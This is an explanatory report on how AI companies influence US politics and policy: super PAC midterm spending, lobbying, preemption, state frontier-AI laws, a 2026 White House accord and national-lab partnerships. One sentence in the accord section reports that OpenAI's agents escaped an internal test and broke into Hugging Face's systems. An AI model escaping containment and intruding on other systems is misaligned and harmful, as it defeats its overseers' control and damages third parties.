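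Public First's $1.6 million in support of Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, is more likely to have affected the result. Foushee narrowly won her primary against a challenger from the left. A modest shift in votes would have been enough to decide the race, but nobody knows whether the advertising caused one. Public First also spent about $1.6 million in Florida's 25th District, supporting the Republican Scott Singer and opposing a rival for the nomination. Singer won the nomination but lost to Moskowitz in November.

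Few voters who saw these advertisements could have known that AI was at stake. In Texas, American Mission promoted Chris Gober as a "Trump conservative" in an advertisement that never explicitly mentioned AI, according to The Texas Tribune. In Illinois, AI and crypto committees ran messages about resisting Trump and only occasionally alluded to their industries, Fortune (2026) reports. We therefore cannot infer from the success of such a campaign whether voters agree with the donors on AI. The winning candidate may still be grateful to the donors, and aware that they could fund an opponent next time.

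Adam Kovacevich, a former Google policy executive who now runs a technology trade group, thinks the spending is partly meant as a message to other politicians. On his account, Leading the Future is warning that it will target anyone who regulates AI without consulting the industry, while Public First is promising to support such people. Leading the Future need not win many races if legislators believe that a vote for regulation might bring several million dollars' worth of hostile advertising against them.

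The visible evidence so far suggests that the threat of AI money does not deter politicians from regulating AI. Leading the Future spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who then came out for state AI regulations that its donors oppose. Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican who had refused White House pressure to drop an AI transparency bill, attacked AI super PACs in his campaign for the state senate and won. Brown's comeback in Ohio has probably weakened the threat further, because Fairshake had taken credit for ending his career in 2024 and then spent $64 million failing to stop his return. But these cases are a biased sample, because politicians who defy a threat get more news coverage than those who quietly drop a bill.

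The spending may also have helped its targets. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety rules, says Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future attacked him. Bores finished within a few thousand votes of the nomination, which Calvin credits to a backlash against the attacks. But over the same months Bores's allies outspent his attackers by more than two to one, which could explain much of the rise. Early reporting gives the backlash theory some support. In November 2025, before most of the money arrived, Weigel's *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* (2025) described the attack as a boost to Bores's campaign. Polls did not settle the matter, because each side gave Transformer a survey that seemed to show its own advertisements working (*Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race*).

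Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) argues more broadly that there was a backlash. It rated every member of Congress from AI sceptic to AI booster and found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost were boosters. To interpret this, we would need to know what share of the Republicans who kept their seats were also boosters. Republicans in Congress tend to support data centres, so many of those who lost would be boosters even if no voter had cared about AI.

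The effect on donors is clearer. After the Bores race, Brockman abandoned a plan to give Leading the Future another $25 million, amid strong objections from OpenAI's employees. An AI company's staff can evidently restrain its leaders' political spending in a way that a campaign-finance regulator cannot. Ron Conway, Leading the Future's only named Democratic funder, said in October that he would not give again. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the same month that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reports that Public First's organisers attribute their own fundraising to anger at Leading the Future.

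### What the networks said, and what the results leave open

Both networks claimed success. Carson called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts" and said Graham's defeat showed that supporting data centres cannot help a candidate. However, an AI company is his network's largest known donor, and Stan notes that most Republicans whom either network backed in the closest races lost. Leading the Future also pointed to its victories, and it plans to spend again in 2028. Its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, said that AI regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate".

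Hunt's remark points to a real advantage for his side. Most bills need 60 of the 100 senators to overcome a filibuster, so 41 opponents can usually block a bill or weaken it before letting it through. Leading the Future can therefore get much of what it wants with a minority of friendly senators, while Public First needs a large majority and a president willing to sign. A poor election for both networks hurts Public First more, at least on federal legislation.

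We cannot know from the election results how the winners will vote. Saurav Ghosh of the Campaign Legal Center, a group that favours stricter campaign-finance rules, predicts that the spending is "absolutely going to pay off once the new Congress takes office". Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, expects members to fear voters more than AI money. The recipients' statements differ. Ben McAdams of Utah, who got $1.1 million in support from the Leading the Future network, has called for federal guardrails on AI. Jimmy Panetta of California, who got nearly $600,000, emphasises innovation and competitiveness, as the network does.

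Even a voting record would be hard to interpret, because super PACs choose candidates who already agree with them, and Panetta may have held those views before the network noticed him. A researcher would have to compare members who received support with similar members who did not, or compare the same member's votes before and after the support. The second method would not work for newly elected members, who have no earlier votes in Congress. Roll calls also omit what happens before a vote, such as a committee chair declining to schedule a bill. A reliable estimate of what the 2026 money achieved is probably years away, and some of its effects may never be measured.

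### Disclosure and spending limits

Some proposed remedies would only enforce existing rules. The Campaign Legal Center (2026) alleged in a May complaint to the Federal Election Commission that American Mission and Think Big were hiding whom they paid by sending the money through shell companies. More than 90% of each committee's spending, over $10 million in all, had gone to two Delaware corporations that registered on the same day and gave mail centres as their addresses, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026). If the allegation is right, voters can see who funds the committees but not who makes their advertisements or what the advertisements cost.

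The DISCLOSE Act, a bill that Democrats have introduced repeatedly, would make nonprofits and other groups that spend on elections name their large donors. Among the AI groups, it would most affect Public First Action, which has tens of millions of dollars from unnamed sources. Opponents say donors to unpopular causes could face harassment, and they cite a 1958 Supreme Court decision that protected the membership lists of the civil-rights group NAACP in Alabama. But courts have generally been more willing to uphold disclosure rules than spending limits. In *Citizens United*, the 2010 ruling that let corporations spend freely on elections, eight of the nine justices upheld the disclosure rules in the case.

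Public Citizen, which wants much less corporate money in politics, also supports the Abolish Super PACs Act, which would cap a donor's gifts to a super PAC at $5,000 a year. The main obstacle is *SpeechNow.org v. FEC*, a 2010 ruling in which a federal appeals court struck down such caps, reasoning that money spent independently of a candidate cannot corrupt that candidate. Supporters of a cap reply that candidates know who is paying for the advertisements, and Kovacevich's account of super PACs as signals to politicians supports this. Public Citizen also favours a constitutional amendment to overturn *Citizens United*. An amendment could remove the legal obstacle, but it would need two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states. Critics object that it would let incumbents set the limits on their opponents' campaigns.

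A cap would also affect donors unequally. Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans, who put $75 million into Leading the Future, could together give it only $20,000 a year, and Amodei, who gave $1 million to Public First, could give only $5,000. But Musk could still buy unlimited advertisements in his own name, because the Supreme Court has protected individuals' independent spending since *Buckley v. Valeo* in 1976.

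## How do AI companies influence rules between elections?

Super PACs spend most of their money around elections, but officials write rules all year. AI companies try to shape those rules through lobbyists, people who move between industry and government, and the technical knowledge they supply. They also warn that regulation will help China, and they make voluntary promises where legislators might otherwise pass laws. These methods have probably softened several rules. But since 2025 Congress has repeatedly failed to pass the law that many of the companies wanted most, a federal law overriding state AI laws. Meanwhile, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most advanced models.

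### Registered lobbying

Companies that lobby the federal government must report each quarter what they spent, which issues they raised, and which agencies and houses of Congress they contacted. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million on lobbying between July and September 2026, more than any other large technology company. The table adds first-quarter figures from Tech Oversight's *$653 million in campaign contributions, armies of lobbyists*, second-quarter figures from Issue One's *Lobbying disclosures reveal Big Tech spends more than $226,000 per day*, and third-quarter figures from Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026).

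| Company | January-March 2026 ($ millions) | April-June ($ millions) | July-September ($ millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 7.1 | almost 6 | 5.9 |
| Nvidia | 1.3 | 1.25 | 2.15 |
| Anthropic | 1.6 | 1.97 | 2.11 |
| OpenAI | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.53 |

In the second quarter, Google's parent Alphabet spent $5.3 million on lobbying and Microsoft spent about $3 million. Alphabet paid 111 lobbyists. Issue One also counted 31 lobbyists at outside firms who represented two or more of the six companies it studied.

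*Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, from the watchdog group POGO, puts third-quarter lobbying spending by Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI at about $7.5 million, up 61% from a year earlier. The companies' own figures add up to $5.79 million. Infobae attributes the gap to accounting, since Nvidia uses a tax-code definition of lobbying and the other two use the definition in the lobbying law.

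These sums are small for the companies on any count. Anthropic's $2.11 million was about 0.02% of what it spent on infrastructure and compute in the same quarter. The growth in spending shows that the companies care more about Washington than they used to, but it is a poor measure of how often they get the policies they want.

Companies also need not disclose in these reports which side they took. Anthropic reported lobbying on AI provisions in a child-safety bill, on chip export controls, and on a bill to make data-centre companies bear electricity costs that households now pay. The filing does not show whether Anthropic wanted any of these to be stricter. OpenAI reported lobbying on antitrust protection for competitors that share information, which could help rivals coordinate on safety or compete less.

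Not all AI company money opposes regulation, as Anthropic's donation to Public First shows, though Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safeguards, told POGO that "all of the money" does. In PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026), Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, thinks the companies are lobbying as much for government policies that support the industry as against regulation. AI touches export controls, power supply, procurement and liability, so a company could gain a great deal in those areas even if it lost every argument about safety rules.

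### People who move between industry and government

David Sacks, a venture capitalist, became the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency in 2025 and remained a partner at his investment firm under White House ethics waivers. Sriram Krishnan joined the White House from Andreessen Horowitz, which later became the largest donor to Leading the Future. In the other direction, Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the government's AI Safety Institute, went to Anthropic, and Dina Powell McCormick, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, became president of Meta. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* describes such hiring as one of several ways companies sought the administration's goodwill, along with donations from Alphabet, Apple, Meta and Microsoft towards a new White House ballroom.

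A former official who joins an AI company knows whom to call in government and what will persuade them. An official who hopes for a job in the industry may go easy on it, and one who came from the industry may share its outlook. But governments also need people who understand the technology, and most of those people have worked for AI companies. A list of job changes is therefore weak evidence of industry influence unless someone can connect them to a government decision.

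In May 2026, Politico published a draft executive order that would have given the government access to advanced models for 90 days before their release. Trump was due to sign it later that month but postponed the ceremony. On 2 June he signed a version that cut the period to 30 days (Defense One, *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order*, 2026). Craig McDonogh, a consultant cited in PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*, says Trump delayed after objections from industry and from Sacks, who had by then left the advisory post. *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (O'Brien, 2026) attributes the postponement to Trump's own concerns.

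Both accounts could be true, if Sacks and others gave Trump those concerns. The shorter window is plausibly a result of industry influence, but the evidence for that comes largely from one person's account. Trump could still have signed the original, so industry did not control the decision. Later steps are harder to trace because the government kept the voluntary framework for these reviews confidential. In September, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged Trump to publish it. The request came from one side of the political fight, since ARI's co-founder Brad Carson also helps run Public First, but publication would let people on any side see what the companies had agreed to.

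### Supplying what agencies do not know

Companies also gain influence by knowing things that officials need to know. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell, Nick Gabrieli and Chinmay Deshpande interviewed 17 experts on AI policy. Fifteen described agenda-setting, in which companies steer officials towards some problems and away from others. Thirteen mentioned advocacy, ten influence over academic research, and nine companies' management of information. Most worried that regulatory capture would leave AI with weak rules or none. The counts reflect which mechanisms the experts found credible in 2024 and don't measure how often those mechanisms worked. The study also predates the state laws and the 2026 White House accord discussed below.

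An AI company can give lawmakers a whole policy as well as facts. OpenAI has published a blueprint for a federal law that includes evaluations for severe risks, outside audits, and safety conditions for selling to the government. According to an analysis from the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), the blueprint looks like a list of duties but is really a sequence, whose most important steps depend on prerequisites that OpenAI does not state. If Congress adopted such a text without building what the audits need, companies would face demanding rules that nobody could apply. Few legislators' offices have their own specialists who could spot that problem.

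Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025) that companies can use safety work to resist oversight. A company that develops its own tests and safeguards can present them as a reason for government to rely on voluntary standards, which the industry largely writes. Yew and Judge base their argument on an analysis of technical practices and the law, and do not measure how often regulators have relied on voluntary standards for this reason. The companies' tests may also be good, and a regulator with no tests of its own might be right to start from them.

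The most systematic evidence suggests that companies do not swamp regulators with technical material, as is commonly feared. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) examined public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. They started with 13,698 comments from ten agencies' proceedings and kept 2,664 after removing very short comments and mass campaigns. They then used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited, and checked its output against about 107 comments they had annotated by hand.

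In comments of equal length, universities, civil society groups and government bodies cited significantly more research and law than businesses did. Tran and colleagues conclude that industry probably does not capture AI policy through public comments alone. This finding is fairly narrow, because they counted what people submitted and not what officials did with it. Companies that can get a meeting at the White House may also have less need to put their best evidence in a public comment. In the earlier research they review, some studies find that businesses affect final rules more than other groups do, while a study of 854 federal rules found that about two-thirds of agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text.

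### The race with China

AI companies appeal to officials' views on China, which many officials hold even if they have no view on safety audits. Abiri (2025) documents this practice in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. In its March 2025 submission to the White House, OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030" and asked for relief from state AI bills. Google wrote in its own submission that month that "policy decisions will determine the outcome" of a global competition.

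Abiri argues that the case for deregulation depends on three assumptions: that any lead America gains by moving faster will last, that regulation slows companies substantially, and that the extra speed helps national security more than the lack of oversight harms it. Abiri rejects all three. For example, the measured performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, so a lead gained by dropping safeguards may soon disappear while the added dangers remain.

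The shrinking gap can also support the opposite conclusion. If America leads by only a few months, a rule that delays each model by three months could use up much of the lead. The dispute depends on how long particular rules would delay a model and how much a lead of a few months matters.

Abiri also says that the argument persists because it serves powerful interests, but shows only that companies use it and officials repeat it. Trump and Vice President JD Vance may have feared China's progress independently of OpenAI. Companies also don't always use the argument to favour less regulation. Anthropic cites China in support of strict limits on chip exports, which would reduce Nvidia's sales.

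### The fight over preemption

Preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, is the best test of the industry's power because companies pressed hard for it and the result is public. In May 2025, the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation as part of Trump's main tax and spending bill. The Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging the Senate to approve it too. Eight large technology companies spent $36 million on federal lobbying on this and many other subjects in the first half of that year, according to Issue One's *As Washington debates major tech and AI policy changes*. Anthropic's Dario Amodei publicly opposed the moratorium, calling it too blunt.

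On 1 July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from the budget bill, even though the House and much of the White House had sided with the AI companies. Some Republican senators and governors had objected that the moratorium would block state laws protecting children and artists.

AI companies kept seeking preemption, a federal override of state AI laws. It was a dominant subject of AI lobbying in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *BGOV Hill Watch Live* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* reports that lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI work that year. Republican leaders failed to attach preemption to the annual defence bill in late 2025. Trump then signed an executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and directed Sacks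 and the White House science adviser to draft a law that would override them. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the companies still needed Congress or the courts to act.

CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) reports that by July 2026, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise was still calling preemption the foundation of anything his party would do on AI. Representative Ted Lieu, a Democrat, said that both parties disliked "preempting with nothing". He pointed to a children's online safety bill that lets states exceed the federal privacy standard. The companies generally want a federal standard that states cannot exceed. Carson, whose network opposed the earlier attempts at preemption, told CNBC that he could accept it as part of a comprehensive federal approach.

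Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that lawmakers had still not agreed in early December. Democrats will control Congress from January, so the companies will probably have to accept federal safety requirements if they want state laws overridden. Having to make that bargain would mean that the companies influence legislators but do not control them.

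### What the states passed, and who supported it

California's first attempt to regulate the largest AI models was SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have made their developers liable for some catastrophic harms. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic asked for amendments, got several of them, and then said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk supported the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

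Newsom signed a milder successor, SB 53, in September 2025. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, report critical incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. Anthropic endorsed the bill before it passed. OpenAI and Meta lobbied against it, according to TechCrunch. OpenAI also wrote to Newsom, asking California to treat companies as compliant if they had made similar commitments to federal or European authorities.

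New York's RAISE Act moved closer to what the industry wanted after the legislature passed it. The legislature had approved fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. Governor Kathy Hochul then persuaded lawmakers to weaken the reporting duties and reduce the penalties, which brought the law closer to California's. The maximum fine for a first violation fell to $1 million. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the signed law. According to CNBC, Leading the Future also supported it, and opposed Alex Bores partly because he had wanted the stronger version. Company pressure may not explain the changes, since a governor might want two large states to have similar rules anyway.

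Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315, the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). A company that already publishes a safety framework can comply with much of the California law by continuing to do so. Audits are a more serious burden because an auditor may find problems that the company would have preferred not to publish.

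### The companies ask for regulation and sign an accord

In September 2026, Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Musk all called for more government oversight of AI. Two months earlier, OpenAI's agents had escaped from an internal test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to the Korea Times' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation*, Trump dismissed efforts to limit the technology as a "conspiracy". Senate Majority Leader John Thune discussed legislation with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, but House Speaker Mike Johnson warned against red tape and suggested that Trump call the AI leaders to a meeting instead.

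A joint request from three of the companies' leaders led to a meeting rather than a law, which suggests that the companies do not control the government. On 29 September, Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. The executives were Amodei, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk for xAI, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* notes that Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos attended without signing.

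The companies promised four layers of checks, which Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes at length:

- internal controls that monitor models for dangerous abilities, such as help with biological weapons, and stop them from hacking other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

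Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. It also has no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. Each company will choose and pay its own auditor, so an auditor who is too strict could lose the client. American accountants faced the same conflict of interest until Congress, after the Enron scandal, created a public board to inspect them, but the Accord includes no such board.

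The White House added deadlines after a meeting on 3 December. It said that the companies had agreed to form the internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the month, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. The companies "will aim" to have their board committees review compliance by the same January date, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) also reports the deadlines. A company that misses one will face embarrassment and perhaps the president's anger, but no fine. The Federal Trade Commission, which can punish deceptive business practices, might be able to act if a company falsely told customers that it had kept its promises.

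Voluntary promises by AI companies can delay a law or lead to one. In July 2023, seven companies made voluntary commitments to President Biden on safety testing and security. The Biden-Harris Administration's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* also said that an executive order was being prepared. The order, issued that October, required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. Trump rescinded it in January 2025. The signatories of the 2026 Accord also wrote that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". But Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises the Accord's terms as an instruction to press ahead and "police yourselves". Congress has so far passed nothing to replace the promises.

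### Self-interest or sincere fear

Critics suspect that AI companies that ask government to regulate them want rules their smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. Dickinson argues that laws written for one technology tend to entrench established firms. Another explanation is that the executives believe their own warnings but cannot slow down alone because of competition, so they need a rule that binds everyone.

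The recent state laws do less to keep out new competitors than critics suppose, because they exempt small companies. New York's requirements, for example, apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. If compliance cost $5 million a year, an invented figure, that would be 1% of revenue for a developer just above the threshold and about 0.1% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue. A start-up below the threshold would pay nothing. Such a law could put a medium-sized challenger at some disadvantage but would hardly keep newcomers out. A federal licence for every developer of a capable model, including those who release open models, would do much more to exclude them.

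The two motives can also coexist. The economist Bruce Yandle observed in 1983 that both Baptists and bootleggers supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales, the Baptists for moral reasons and the bootleggers because the bans were good for business. A single AI company may fear an accident and also notice that a particular rule would hurt its competitors more.

The best evidence of sincerity would be support for a rule that burdens the company more than its rivals. Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 does not quite qualify, because Anthropic already published a safety framework and the law mainly made others do the same. Its opposition to the 2025 moratorium is somewhat stronger evidence, since the moratorium would have spared it from state rules. Its call for an industry-wide slowdown is ambiguous, because a slowdown would tend to preserve the leading company's position. Musk's support for SB 1047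 is also ambiguous, because xAI was behind at the time and might have gained from a rule that slowed the leaders.

OpenAI's record has more contradictions. In 2023, Altman asked the Senate to create an agency to license powerful models. The company opposed SB 1047 in 2024 and sought relief from state laws in 2025. It may consistently prefer federal rules, or it may support regulation in general but resist each bill that might pass.

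The next Congress should provide a better test of whether companies' calls for oversight are sincere or attempts at capture. Current proposals include mandatory incident reports, continuous independent evaluation of frontier models, and a "kill switch" that would let developers shut their systems down. Capture becomes more likely if a company that called for oversight in September lobbies privately to remove the penalties from such a bill, while sincerity becomes more likely if it accepts strict enforcement without asking for preemption in return. Internal emails about whom a rule would hurt would be better evidence than either, and would help meet Carpenter and Moss's requirement that anyone alleging capture show intent.

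### Remedies

Federal cooling-off periods already bar most senior officials from lobbying their former agency for a year after leaving, and former senators from lobbying Congress for two. Longer periods would make inside contacts less valuable but would also discourage some specialists from taking government jobs. The main restrictions cover only contacting officials on somebody else's behalf, so a former official can still advise a company's lobbyists in private or give the president a personal opinion. A longer ban might therefore not have stopped Sacks from objecting to the May draft. For people who come from industry, rules on selling investments and staying out of decisions that affect those investments probably matter more.

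Governments could address the companies' advantage in knowledge by hiring their own technical experts. Britain founded what is now its AI Security Institute in 2023 with an initial £100 million, and its staff test frontier models themselves. The US Commerce Department has a smaller counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Government testers can check a company's claim that a rule is unworkable or that a model is safe, but they need the company's permission or a legal power to examine an unreleased model. AI companies can also offer these testers far higher pay. Some turnover is therefore unavoidable, and an agency needs enough staff to keep working when several leave for Anthropic or OpenAI.

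Congress could improve disclosure by requiring lobbying reports to state a company's position on each bill, which would show whether its private requests matched its public calls for regulation. Companies could object that they often support one clause of a bill and oppose another, but the reports could include space to explain this. The administration could also publish its framework for reviewing frontier models, with security details removed, without waiting for Congress.

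## What do AI companies and the national laboratories give each other?

AI companies try to shape the government's rules while also supplying the national laboratories with models, chips, computing credits and engineers. In return, the companies get expert feedback, access to scientific data and supercomputers, and the prestige of working with the institutions that built the atomic bomb. Since 2025, OpenAI's models have run on a classified supercomputer used for nuclear weapons research, and in October 2026 eleven companies pledged $2.4 billion in tools and credits to the Genesis Mission. The public knows much less about the terms, including whether companies may train commercial models on laboratory data and who owns the resulting discoveries.

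### What each side wants

The weapons laboratories were among the first users of electronic computers, and for decades they got the most powerful machines early. Frontier AI came instead from private companies, which built it for commercial customers. In Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, Aric Hagberg, who leads computational science at Los Alamos, said, "We find ourselves not in a leadership role here." Laboratories have to get frontier models from companies because no laboratory could spare the billions of dollars it costs to train one.

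At Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, researchers connected Google's AlphaEvolve system to Frontier, one of the world's fastest supercomputers. AlphaEvolve writes many variants of a program, and the researchers test which run faster or use less energy while giving correct answers. According to MeriTalk's *Oak Ridge National Laboratory Explores How AI Can Accelerate Scientific Discovery*, the computer scientist Oscar Hernandez said that work that could take months or even years had taken days. The results depended heavily on how the team defined the goal, and experts still have to check the code before anyone uses it. Google provided AlphaEvolve through an early-access programme, so it presumably learned how well the system works on demanding scientific software.

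The laboratories give AI companies expert feedback that is hard to buy elsewhere, because few other employers have as many physicists and chemists who can tell a good answer from a merely plausible one. In early 2025, more than 1,000 scientists at nine laboratories spent a day trying frontier models on problems from their own fields. They rated the answers and gave structured comments to guide future development, according to OpenAI's *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025).

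Data may matter more to the companies in the long run, because they have already used much of the good text on the public internet. CSIS, a Washington think tank, argues in *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships* that the laboratories can offer decades of archived measurements, many of them never organised for a computer to learn from, and can create new data by simulating ageing materials or nuclear reactions in fine detail. CSIS expects a loop in which a model proposes experiments, a supercomputer simulates them, and the results train a better model. Congress put $150 million into such work in its 2025 tax and spending law. Companies cannot take classified data away, so the data they can use commercially is probably on subjects such as chemistry, materials and climate.

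Some of this data is free to everyone. Los Alamos contributed to Open Molecules 2025, a large set of molecular simulations led by Meta, according to the laboratory's news page. Meta and its partners published the set, so rival companies can train on it too. An agreement that gave one company exclusive access to such data would be a much more valuable favour.

The exchange also includes hardware and land. Lux, a supercomputer with more than 4,000 AMD accelerators, opened to scientists at Oak Ridge in November 2026. AMD paid part of the cost and gets a prominent showcase for chips that compete with Nvidia's. Half of the computing time goes to the Genesis Mission and the rest is for sale, according to TechRadar's *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* (2026). In July 2025 the Department of Energy chose four of its sites, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina, where private developers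 could build data centres and power plants.

The value of prestige is harder to measure. When the companies announced their $2.4 billion at a White House summit, President Trump gave national medals to Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Lisa Su of AMD and Sergey Brin of Alphabet, whose companies had all made pledges. But he also honoured Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Michael Dell of Dell Technologies, whose companies are not among the 11, so a medal did not depend on a pledge. The medal did not protect Nadella's company either, since the administration had announced hours earlier that it was suspending Microsoft from a visa programme, according to The Straits Times' *Trump secures US$2.4 billion AI pledge as he honours tech executives*.

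### OpenAI's models at Los Alamos

On 30 January 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that it would install one of OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, on its supercomputer Venado. Hewlett Packard Enterprise had built Venado the year before with Nvidia chips. Researchers from the three nuclear weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, would share Venado. OpenAI would work on the installation with Microsoft, then its preferred supplier of compute, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025).

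In May, an OpenAI representative arrived at Los Alamos with armed guards and locked metal briefcases containing the weights of o3, then OpenAI's newest reasoning model. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who has a copy and suitable computers can run the model. Most customers never receive the weights and instead send their questions over the internet to computers that run the model for the AI company.

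Los Alamos had always planned to move Venado to a classified network, according to *Venado's yearlong voyage powers vital AI science* (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025), published in mid-May as the move was starting. On 28 August, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that o3 was running on Venado and that the machine had moved "earlier this year". Vox dates the move to August, but the laboratory's own chronology is more likely to be right.

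The move cut off several unclassified research projects that had been using Venado. Partly for that reason, Los Alamos planned two more supercomputers, Mission for weapons research and Vision for more open science. Hewlett Packard Enterprise is building both with Nvidia's newest platform, according to the Department of Energy's *NNSA, LANL Codesign Next-Gen Supercomputers with Tech Partners* (2026).

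Researchers now use Venado to study how plutonium ages and how to guard against biological threats, among other security work. The NNSA's acting head said in August 2025 that the agency was using its computing power and AI to analyse diagnostic data, design experiments and improve how its facilities run. The United States has not tested a nuclear weapon since 1992, so the laboratories rely on simulation and on records of more than 1,000 earlier tests to judge whether old warheads would still work. Public accounts do not separate o3's contribution from that of Venado's conventional physics simulations. The laboratories design and maintain warheads but do not operate them, so none of this work involves a model in launch decisions.

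A copy of the weights is therefore on a government machine, but OpenAI and Los Alamos did not explain in their announcements who owns that copy or how long the laboratories may keep it. Venado has no connection to the wider internet, so OpenAI cannot remotely switch the model off, read what researchers type or change the model's behaviour. If OpenAI and the government fell out, the laboratories could keep running o3, though perhaps in breach of a licence. They would lose access to newer models, since someone has to carry each one in.

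OpenAI also has some role in how the laboratories use its models. For nuclear security work, it promised "careful and selective review of use cases" and advice on AI safety from its researchers with security clearances. It did not say who would carry out the review. If OpenAI can refuse a use, a private company has a veto over part of the government's weapons research, but if its researchers only advise, their role is similar to that of the engineers any supplier sends to help a large customer.

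Gary Grider, who directs high-performance computing at Los Alamos, told Vox he was "surprised how fast people became dependent on" the model. Los Alamos has since reported that use rose over the partnership's first year. These statements are evidence that the model is popular, but they don't show how hard it would be to replace.

### The order behind the Genesis Mission

President Trump created the Genesis Mission on 24 November 2025 by Executive Order 14363. The order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), compares the effort in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project. It requires the energy secretary to build a platform that combines the laboratories' supercomputers, commercial cloud computing, AI models, federal scientific data and robotic equipment. Scientists are to use the platform to train models for their own fields and to create AI agents that test hypotheses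 and run experiments.

Section 5(c) governs dealings with outside partners, including AI companies. It requires the secretary to make sure that partnerships protect federal research and "maximize public benefit", and sets four specific tasks:

- write standard agreements for joint research, for using data and for sharing models;
- set clear policies on who owns, licenses and sells inventions from the programme, including those that come out of experiments directed by AI, and on trade secrets;
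- impose uniform, strict rules on data access and cybersecurity for partners outside the government;
- vet the people and organisations that want access.

Other parts of the order set deadlines. The secretary had 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges, 120 days to plan how to bring in outside data, and 270 days to try to demonstrate a working platform. The tasks in section 5(c) have no deadline, so the department could sign up partners and start projects before it had settled who would own the results. The order also gives outsiders no right to sue if officials neglect these tasks, and it does not define "public benefit".

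The ownership policy will have to account for American court rulings that only a human can be an inventor. If an AI agent proposes a new alloy and a robot makes it, with little human thought involved, there may be no patent to license. The valuable assets would then be the recipe, which a company might keep as a trade secret, and the experimental data, which could train its next model. The rules on trade secrets and data may therefore matter more than those on patents.

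Vetting matters because each new partner gives thieves another way in. CSIS notes that classified weapons systems run on closed networks, but much of the surrounding research does not. An intruder seeking only an AI company's trade secrets could end up inside a system close to nuclear work, and the government might mistake commercial theft for preparation for an attack. CSIS recommends checking the identity of everyone who uses the shared data and keeping the most sensitive data inside the laboratories.

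The secretary must work with the president's science adviser and the special adviser for AI and crypto to draw up the arrangements for partners. When Trump signed the order, the special adviser was David Sacks, who was still a partner in an investment firm. That is a good reason to read the terms, though it does not show that they favoured investors.

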